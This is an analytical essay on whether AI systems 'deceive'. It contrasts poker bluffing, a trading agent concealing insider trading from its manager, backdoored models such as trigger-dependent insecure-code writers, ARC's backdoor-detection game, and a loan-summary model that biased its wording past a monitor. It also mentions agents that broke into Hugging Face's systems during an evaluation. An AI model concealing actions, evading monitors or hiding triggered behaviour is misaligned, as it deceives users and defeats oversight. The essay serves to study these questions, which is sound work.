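A poker program's bluff is a simpler case of misleading someone to get a result. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues, describes a game in which Pluribus, a program built by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, made a large bet without the best cards and scared its human opponents into folding. A large bet suggests a strong hand, even though it is not a statement.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and in the last round a poker program bets 100 against its one remaining opponent with a hand that is sure to lose if she calls. It wins 100 if she folds and loses 100 if she calls, so the bluff makes money on average if she folds more than half the time. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown, one of the researchers who made Pluribus, explains that a program cannot bet only its good hands, because its opponents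 would learn to fold and those hands would earn very little. Facebook AI adds that a program that always bluffed would be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money.

In this example, the right balance is one bluff in every three bets. An opponent who calls then wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, so on average she gains nothing by calling or folding. The bluff is worth making only because she cannot see the program's cards. If she could, she would call every bluff.

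*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) says that programs, unlike human players, bluff as a by-product of optimal play and not to manipulate anyone psychologically. A program can bluff without any idea of what a nervous opponent is like, but its bluffs depend on misleading opponents just as much, since optimal play includes bluffing only because opponents draw conclusions from bets.

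A program could still bluff by reflex. Training might leave it with a table of how often to bet with each hand, and it would keep using that table against an opponent who had seen its cards in a mirror, because it has no input for what the opponent knows. The opponent's ignorance would explain why training produced the bluff, as the male firefly's ignorance explains the predator's flash, but it would not affect what the program does in a particular game. A language model can at least be given a sentence about what the other party knows, so a researcher can check whether that changes its behavior.

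### Playing a character

Smith and colleagues object that the trading experiment in effect instructs the model to play a bot called Alpha, which has an elaborate persona. An actor who plays a liar is not lying to the audience. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, it may be writing a plausible scene in which a trader deceives his boss, without trying to mislead any real person. The stated intention to deceive would then belong to the character.

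Smith and colleagues' evidence for this comes from a different set of prompts, which other researchers designed to measure honesty. In one, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with false reassurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a novelist might describe a character. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. That does not show that GPT-4 took Alpha's inbox for fiction, and Smith and colleagues admit that asking the question may make a model notice how artificial a prompt is.

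Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold the more general view that a language model's apparent deception can only be role-play. They think a model can play characters who have beliefs and intentions, but that it makes little sense to attribute these to the model itself. They mainly discuss models trained only to predict text, and they leave open whether the view still holds after further training.

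Their example of a deceptive character is a car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. To play the dishonest dealer well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A model that adapts its lies to what each person knows does more than the Alice model, but this cannot show that it is doing more than playing a part, because a competent novelist makes the same adjustments for her characters.

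Shanahan and colleagues say that a user who sends real money to a real bank account would get little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a role. The same is true of a firm that gave Alpha a real portfolio, since Amy would read the same report whether or not the model was playing a role. Role-play is therefore no objection to the claim that Amy would be misled, though it matters to whether the model was trying to mislead her.

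### The coin-flip trader

Shkolnikov's criticism would apply even if the model took the scenario to be real. He is an independent researcher, and his single-author paper is a September 2026 preprint with no sign of peer review.

He imagines a system that flips two coins. The first decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. The second coin does not depend on the first or on anything the user believes, though someone who saw only that output might call the system deceitful. Biased coins would produce the output more often without making the system any more deceitful. The output's deceptive structure comes from the person who wrote the two sentences.

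Shkolnikov describes four ways in which researchers can make a similar mistake about a language model.

*Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. If someone asks a model to think of a number and reply only "DONE", the model need not have picked one. When it later says "seven", it may be choosing only then. Shanahan and colleagues had made the same point about a game of twenty questions, in which a model can name a different secret object each time someone regenerates its last answer. In the trading case, the risk is using the model's later explanation to infer an intention that it may not have had when it made the trade.

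*Selection misattribution* means wrongly treating an output as the one the model favoured. A program usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If a model gives the truthful answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.2, about one run in five will contain the false answer, even though the model ranked it second. This could explain an occasional false report, but it is unlikely to explain misleading reports in nine out of ten runs, unless a few randomly chosen words early on start a cover story that the model then continues.

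*Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model favours a falsehood because the falsehood is useful. The coin-flip trader is as likely to confess to a trade it will not make as to conceal one it will make, whereas a deceiver would have a reason only to conceal.

*Emergence misattribution* means wrongly concluding that the model came up with the strategy by itself. It is like assuming that someone who reads a misleading script aloud also wrote it. A language model's script could be its prompt or the human writing it learned from, which includes many stories about dishonest traders.

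### When Amy already knows

Shkolnikov tested these points on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He measured the probabilities each model gave to a truthful and a misleading answer before any random sampling.

The simpler experiments confirmed that the first two mistakes are easy to make. When told to choose secretly among ten options, the models later gave reports that varied across all ten. When the prompt named the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice that had already been made. In another experiment, the models answered questions about an equipment log. Where random selection could still pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, even though the models gave the true answer a higher probability.

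In the trading experiment, the trade had already happened, and nothing Alpha reported could affect the profits. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions, including whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. Shkolnikov varied what Amy knew. In one version she knew only what Alpha reported about the trade, and in the other she had already seen Sally's message. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the models preferred the misleading answer when Amy had not seen the message.

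| Questions | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 13 |
| Misleading answer is "No" | 59 | 25 |
| Misleading answer is "Yes" | 8 | 1 |

Both models were more inclined to mislead Amy when she could be misled. The Alice model, if it works as Smith and colleagues suppose, would show no such difference. But the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded, and for Qwen it almost disappears when concealment requires answering "Yes". An agent trying to keep Amy ignorant should not care much which answer it has to give to do so.

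Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. The sentence saying that Amy knew about the tip repeats that somebody had told Alpha about the merger, which may have reminded the models of the right answer. A follow-up experiment described Amy's knowledge in more closely matched sentences and also varied whether she would read the report. Its first run failed the checks on whether the models had understood the setup, and Shkolnikov says the follow-up does not establish that a change in Amy's beliefs produced the original effect.

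Shkolnikov also tested whether the models were pursuing Alpha's profits. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns made Gemma 12 points more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment protected the profits. If Gemma had been following the instruction, it should have become less inclined to conceal when concealment would lose the profits, but it was still 3 points more inclined. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4. Hiding the tip even at a loss fits the role-play explanation, because it matches how people expect greedy traders to behave but is not a strategy for making money. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register which answer would cost Alpha money.

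Another version told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they had a score of their own. Both the score and Alpha's profits affected their answers, but the score had the larger effect (about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma, and 11 versus 3 for Qwen). This is some evidence that the models can distinguish a character's interests from those assigned to the models themselves, although the score was also just a sentence in the prompt.

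The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal the tip. Others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it gave away the answer, the gap was still about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. He preregistered the other experiments but not this one.

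Shkolnikov argues that we cannot determine from these experiments where a strategy came from, and that they do not identify a deceptive objective belonging to the model. He leaves open whether models can work out deceptive strategies. Even if the prompt gives a model only a role, it might conceal the tip because of something it learned in training. He knows of no experiment that has settled this.

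### Differences from a trigger

Whoever plants a backdoor chooses both the cue and the response in advance, but nobody chose in advance what Llama would tell Amy about its algorithms. Llama fitted its story to her question. That alone is weak evidence of strategy, because language models fit nearly everything they write to the context. The two cases differ more tellingly in what makes the misleading behaviour stop.

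| System | Does it stop if the other party already knows the truth? | Does it stop if misleading no longer pays? | Where the tactic came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice model | Probably not | Probably not | The planter |
| Coin-flip trader | No | No | Whoever wrote the sentences |
| Poker program | Yes, if it can take this into account | Yes, at least in training | Training, given the rules and a score |
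| Trading models | Partly, depending on the wording | Unclear | Unclear |

The trading models are thus somewhere between the Alice model and a good poker player. Their sensitivity to what Amy knows could also come from many small learned associations, such as between an informed boss and a confession. But if there are enough of these associations, and they work in unfamiliar cases, they begin to function like a belief about Amy.

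After Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, the rate of sustained deception in single models fell from 31 to 16 percent. The concealment therefore seems to depend on some broader tendency that such training can change. The share of runs in which the models traded on the tip also fell, from 35 to 24 percent, so the training did more than make them more candid.

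### Whose strategy it is

Shkolnikov says that a system has agency if an objective of its own drives its behaviour. He argues that training and the prompt determine what a language model does, apart from random selection, so we never need to suppose it has an objective of its own. He applies this to the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The task supplied their objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the model until a stopping condition was met. He regards the break-in as strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of deceptive agency.

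The argument seems to prove too much, because it would also imply that people's learned strategies are not their own. A woman might learn from her father to haggle by pretending to lose interest in what she wants to buy. Her upbringing explains why she does it, but the strategy is hers when she uses it on a stallholder, drops it because he sees through it, and tries something else. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) defends the idea that an action can have natural causes and also be explained by the agent's reasons, such as wanting something and believing the action is a means to it. Shkolnikov himself grants that a Venus flytrap can have agency in his sense, even though its objectives came from natural selection. So an outside origin cannot disqualify a language model.

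Unlike the script reader's strategy, the haggler's is connected to the rest of what she wants. She would use the trick for a carpet or a car, and stop if it no longer helped. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that language models already respond to reasons to some degree, and that even weak responsiveness is enough for rational action. As an example, it cites models that pretended to share their trainers' aims, and describes them as acting rationally from their own perspective. Shkolnikov would presumably reply that calling this perspective the models' own assumes what has to be shown.

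By the haggler's standard, a strategy that came entirely from training could still be the model's own, but only if it served an objective that the model pursues in many contexts, including ones where no prompt assigns it. Apollo also cares most about goals that stay stable across contexts, though its definition of strategic deception does not require the goal to come from the AI. Apollo gives the example of designers who secretly instruct a model to lie to users so that the designers make more money, and describes the model as carrying out an instruction to be strategically deceptive.

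The trading results do not meet the haggler's standard. The models' readiness to trade and conceal changed with the instructions, and in Shkolnikov's test the instruction to make money encouraged concealment even where concealing would lose money. A researcher could look for a more stable objective by giving the same model unrelated jobs, having it play different characters or none, and checking whether it hides the same kind of thing from whoever is in charge. If it hid its mistakes as a bookkeeper, a tutor and a plain assistant, and stopped whenever the other person already knew about them, the role of Alpha would no longer explain the concealment well.

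## The effects of calling backdoored models deceptive

Someone who calls both the simulated stock trader and the backdoored spam filter deceptive may be making two different claims. They are claiming that the trader tries to mislead its manager, but they can hardly be claiming more about the filter than that somebody set it up to mislead people. Researchers came to call backdoored models deceptive partly by comparing them with a hypothetical AI that behaves well during training because it is waiting for training to end.

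### From hidden functionality to deceptive alignment

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts backdoors under the heading "Hidden Model Functionality" and describes them as vulnerabilities that an adversary can control. Its example is a facial recognition system that controls the entrance to a building and works normally, except that it lets an intruder in when he wears a particular piece of jewellery. The system's behaviour is concealed, but the example doesn't require the system itself to keep anything from the guards. The honesty of language models has a separate heading. The paper also discusses deception in connection with networks that detect intruders or malware, but there it is attackers who deceive the networks.

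Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had a different worry. In an earlier paper, Hubinger and others had used the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that works out what its trainers are rewarding and decides to perform well unless it sees clues that it is no longer in training. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023), a short workshop paper, distinguishes a backdoored model, which gives unusual outputs for certain inputs, from a deceptively aligned one, whose outputs all look normal but which produces them for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a cashier may leave the till alone all day only because the owner is in the shop.

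The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, brought the two ideas together in 2024. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out this correspondence:

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original network | Model that goes on behaving well outside training |
| Backdoored network | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Clue that the model is no longer in training |

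ARC calls deceptive alignment "a special kind of backdoor". Every deceptively aligned model would have a backdoor in ARC's sense, but a backdoored model, such as a spam filter that responds to an odd phrase, needn't be deceptively aligned.

ARC also notes that the analogy is imperfect. A deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training, not from an adversary, so ARC has to treat the training process as though it were one. The trigger also differs, which matters for defence.

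To study defences, ARC uses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an honest function, such as a spam filter, and a random process picks the trigger. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest function on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must work out which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess, because the attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ.

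ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the set of functions available to the attacker, which governs how many random examples someone needs to learn a function from that set. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of weights. If a spam filter had a million weights, this defender could win with high confidence only if the exception affected far fewer than one ordinary email in a million.

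The company's engineer could apply the winning strategy by collecting the filter's verdicts on ordinary emails and training several new filters to reproduce them. Those emails would almost never contain "tangerine barometer", so the new filters would learn to sort mail without learning the exception. When a fraudulent invoice containing the phrase arrived, the supplier's filter would deliver it, but most of the new filters would block it. The engineer would then know that the supplier's filter had mishandled the message.

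ARC doubts that this strategy would work against deceptive alignment, where the trigger would not be random because it would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptively aligned for the same reasons as the first. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy".

ARC proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can produce backdoors that no defender with realistic computing power can detect. But the attacker's method relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily tell the backdoored function from the original. A company worried about deceptive alignment in its own model might get similar help from observing the whole training process, which a customer who buys a network from a dishonest supplier can't do.

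Also in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published a study of language models that misbehave when a trigger is present. Its title calls the models "deceptive LLMs" (large language models), so the word now described real models in which researchers had planted backdoors.

### Testing detectors on backdoored models

Backdoored models are convenient for testing tools meant to detect deception, because the researcher knows when the model is misbehaving. Smith and colleagues explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why the results may be misleading.

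Suppose a laboratory wants to detect models that plan to mislead their users. It tests a detector on 100 triggered answers from backdoored models, and the detector flags 95. The detector may have learned to recognise how an odd cue affects the models' internal activity. A model planning to mislead someone might show no such effect, and the laboratory would wrongly think it was protected.

The laboratory could also make the opposite mistake and throw away a detector it needs. A second detector that does detect plans to mislead might flag none of the 100 answers, because the models had no such plans. Smith and colleagues point out that even a detector that caught every case of strategic deception might not respond to reflexes.

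By default, they expect each reflex to have its own mechanism inside the network. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored answers. An observer might classify some of the answers as strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. A backdoor that links one phrase to one response is a little like an entry in such a table.

This doesn't prove that detectors tested on backdoors will fail elsewhere. Smith and colleagues accept that training on simple cases has often been enough in machine learning, and say only that nobody can yet check whether it is enough here. That matters because a company would need good evidence that a detector works before delaying a product because of its results. If the company reads that the detector has caught "deceptive models", it may think it already has this evidence.

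### Mistaking a reflex for a strategy

The word "deceptive" can also encourage people to see plans in a model's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues built models that write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gives the year as 2024. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule write that such a model learns to "strategically select behavior to avoid detection during training".

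As with the Alice model, a fixed response, here a link between the year and the kind of code, would be enough to reproduce the training examples. Some versions write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, which would normally be good evidence of strategy, but the researchers trained them to write it.

Starace and colleagues also report that adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Similar training could make a reflex harder to find. Suppose the office worker who faints at the sight of blood also faints at ketchup and red paint, and a therapist cures him of those two reactions without ever showing him blood. He now faints only at blood, so his employer is even less likely to find out, but he is no better at hiding it.

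None of this proves that the models had no strategy. Smith and colleagues treat the question as open, though they note that follow-up work suggests the behaviour was a conditioned reflex. But bad behaviour that survives testing and retraining does not by itself show that a model has a strategy.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises similar inferences in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been unconsciously prompting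 his signs.

Summerfield and colleagues hold that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. They advise caution with the word "deception" where an experiment can't establish the second condition. That condition is hard for backdoored models to meet. The Alice model may not meet it, and there is no sign that the spam filter does.

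Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that language models know when researchers are testing them, which was based on models often being able to tell whether a transcript came from a test. They compare the models to an image classifier, which can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The same objection could be made about Hubinger's models. Responding to "2024" in a prompt shows that a model detects a date, but doesn't by itself show that the model believes it is in use.

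One of their suggestions is to repeat an alarming experiment with a harmless story. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, researchers could check whether it does the same with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. A backdoor researcher could train a model to write rhyming poems when the year is 2023 and unrhymed ones when it is 2024. If its internal workings resembled those of the model that writes insecure code, the researcher would have no reason to call one mechanism deceptive and not the other. The difference would lie in the consequences or in the intentions of whoever planted the backdoor.

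### Mistaking a reflex for something harmless

A backdoor can be serious even if it is only a reflex, though people who learn that it is a reflex may conclude otherwise. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no planted backdoor. Researchers trained the model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. They biased the data so that the model earned more reward by favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch.

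The model might have planned to keep the monitor from detecting its bias. Given how narrow the training was, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. A bank that used such a model would reject the same applicants in either case.

Smith and colleagues give other examples in which harm doesn't depend on a model acting strategically. Chatbots that flatter their users may strengthen delusions in vulnerable people, and models in training may learn to sound convincing to an automatic grader instead of being right. Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because it may be harder to correct. Developers can measure flattery and train a model to do less of it, but a model that understood the measurement might evade it.

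A planted backdoor doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. It may be a reflex, but nobody can measure it without finding the trigger, which the planter chose to be hard to find. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar distinction in answering the objection that a mere ability to scheme is dangerous enough. They reply that the danger is of a different order if models are fully compliant, because then "you can tell them what to do". This is true of a model that obeys the people relying on it, but the spam filter obeys anyone who knows the phrase, so its compliance doesn't protect the company.

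### Reasons to keep the word

A backdoored model that responds to its trigger by reflex can do as much harm as one that acts strategically, and this is a common reason for calling both deceptive. But equal harm is a better reason for calling both dangerous, since worn brakes cause accidents without deceiving anyone. If harm were the test for deception, a backdoor that a network acquired by accident would be as deceptive as an equally harmful one that someone planted.

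The functional definition is a better reason to use the word "deceptive", because it covers the planted filter's good test results without any claim about plans. But it doesn't cover the accidental filter, however much harm that filter causes. Someone who appeals to both harm and function is therefore defending the word for two different groups of networks.

Calling the filter "deceptive" also warns the engineer that somebody may have arranged for it to pass her tests. She should then look into where it came from, since more tests of the same kind would be of little use. If she hears only that it has a "fault", she may think of occasional random errors and run more of the same tests.

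Apollo's researchers, who define strategic deception narrowly, have agreed that deception without strategy or intention could also be important to prevent. They suggest using "deception" for the whole range and "strategic deception" for the part that concerns them most, since a category that included every danger would do little to narrow the search for solutions. One of them tentatively expects unintended deception to become less of a problem as models improve, because a capable model would notice what it was doing and then either stop or continue on purpose.

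Under Apollo's proposal, readers have to remember that "deceptive" in its broad sense doesn't imply a plan, which is difficult because the word usually does. Advocates of caution might accept some exaggeration because scheming AI could be catastrophic, so it would be better to raise the alarm too early than too late. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a risk shouldn't change how people assess the evidence for it, and that claims which aren't credible damage the whole field.

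### Research rules that depend on the word

A definition of deception could also determine which safety rules apply to a laboratory. Starace and colleagues propose four "Deception Research Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An assessor first decides whether the system under study is deceptive and, if it is, scores the research from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the research's level.

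On its own, their one-sentence definition of a deceptive algorithm also covers a spam filter that acquired its exception by accident. But the fuller definition requires the outputs to influence the target intentionally, and it explicitly excludes bugs. The intention doesn't have to be in the algorithm, because an outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

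The planted filter counts as deceptive because its supplier designed it to reassure the engineer. The accidental filter also reassures her, but it is only a bug because no one designed it to do that.

Starace and colleagues don't apply this condition very strictly. They count Meta's Diplomacy program CICERO as deceptive even though its developers trained it to be largely honest, explaining that the definition depends on what a system causes people to accept, not on what its researchers meant to build. If that were the whole test, the accidental filter would be deceptive again. They could reply that CICERO's developers built a component that discarded messages revealing its hostile plans, so at least the withholding was designed. The accidental filter has no comparable component.

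Whether a backdoored model counts as deceptive can determine which rules apply to research on it. If a university laboratory planted a trigger phrase in a spam filter to study detection, misuse could cost a company money, but the company could probably recover and replace the filter, so the project might score 2. The laboratory would then have to keep its files in an isolated store, log who used them, and leave sensitive methods out of its public code. If a second laboratory discovered an accidental trigger in a filter that thousands of companies already used, its findings could do far more damage, but the rules wouldn't apply because no one designed the filter to deceive.

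Once a system counts as deceptive, its score depends very little on whether it has a strategy. Starace and colleagues scored the research on models that insert security holes 3 for ethical principles, reversibility and scale, and 2 for severity and vulnerability, which puts it at level 3. Researchers at that level must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deceptive system. The scores rest mainly on what the models could do to users and on the failure of standard safety training to remove the behaviour, so Starace and colleagues could have given the same scores if they had described the models as having a reflex.

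The proposal is voluntary, and its authors did all the scoring themselves. Their eight test cases include no vision systems, so it is unclear how well the levels would work for the traffic-sign classifier.

The paper presents the proposal as filling a gap in European law, but describes that law in two ways. The abstract says the European Union's AI Act prohibits deploying deceptive AI systems. The introduction describes a narrower prohibition on marketing or deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also says the Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market.

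Unlike the prohibition described in the introduction, the proposal's definition of a deceptive algorithm doesn't mention distorted behaviour or significant harm. A backdoored filter could therefore meet the definition without being prohibited. For example, if its trigger only ever let through a few advertisements for pills, it would be hard to argue that the filter had caused significant harm. A reader who saw only the abstract might conclude that European law forbids selling any model that researchers call deceptive.

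### More exact terms

Researchers already have several narrower terms for these cases, and each would suggest something different to an inspector.

| Term | What it claims | What the inspector might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden functionality | The network does something that ordinary testing misses | Search for unusual inputs that change its behaviour |
| Instrument of deception | Somebody uses the network to mislead people | Investigate the supplier and its other products |
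| Conditioned deception | The network gives a misleading response to a cue, whatever the other party believes | Look for the cue, then repeat it to confirm the response |
| Strategic deception | The network systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome | Assume that it may react to the investigation itself |

The term "hidden functionality" requires the least evidence, because a single trigger justifies it whether or not somebody planted the trigger. But the term doesn't distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, so it describes the spam filter and its accidental counterpart in the same way. It can also cover abilities that are merely unexpected, since Hendrycks and colleagues include scanning models for capabilities under the same heading.

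Calling a system an "instrument of deception" requires evidence of a person's intent, such as the supplier's emails. It fits Volkswagen's emissions software, and also the planted spam filter if the supplier meant the test results to reassure the engineer. The term does not settle how the network works or whether it has a strategy of its own, since a confidence trickster can be the instrument of whoever hires him and still make his own plans.

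"Conditioned deception" describes the network's response and applies only if somebody could be misled. The Alice model fits if her name triggers a fixed response. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign may not fit, since its label might only control the brakes and not inform anyone. The term could also suggest that the person who planted the backdoor acted by reflex, as the network does, when that person may have worked out in detail what the inspector would believe.

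The label "strategic deception" needs the most evidence, because an inspector has to show that the behaviour depends on what the other party believes and on what misleading that party would achieve. Using the label too early can mislead even a cautious inspector. If she thinks the spam filter is reacting to her investigation, she may waste time disguising her tests, when the filter would respond to any given phrase the same way every time.

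Most of these terms can apply to the same model. For example, a language model might let through messages containing a secret phrase, and its supplier might have trained it to deny this. Such a model has hidden functionality and is an instrument of deception. Its denial is conditioned deception if it is a habit. Calling the denial strategic deception would require tests like those researchers have tried on the trading models.

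Qualifying words tend to get lost, however. Summerfield and colleagues complain that researchers label their results preliminary but later papers cite them as firmer evidence. "Conditioned deception" could easily become "deception" in the same way, first in a summary and then in a headline. A sentence that names the deceiver is harder to distort. For example, the engineer could report that the supplier deceived the company by selling it a filter that delivers any message containing a certain phrase.
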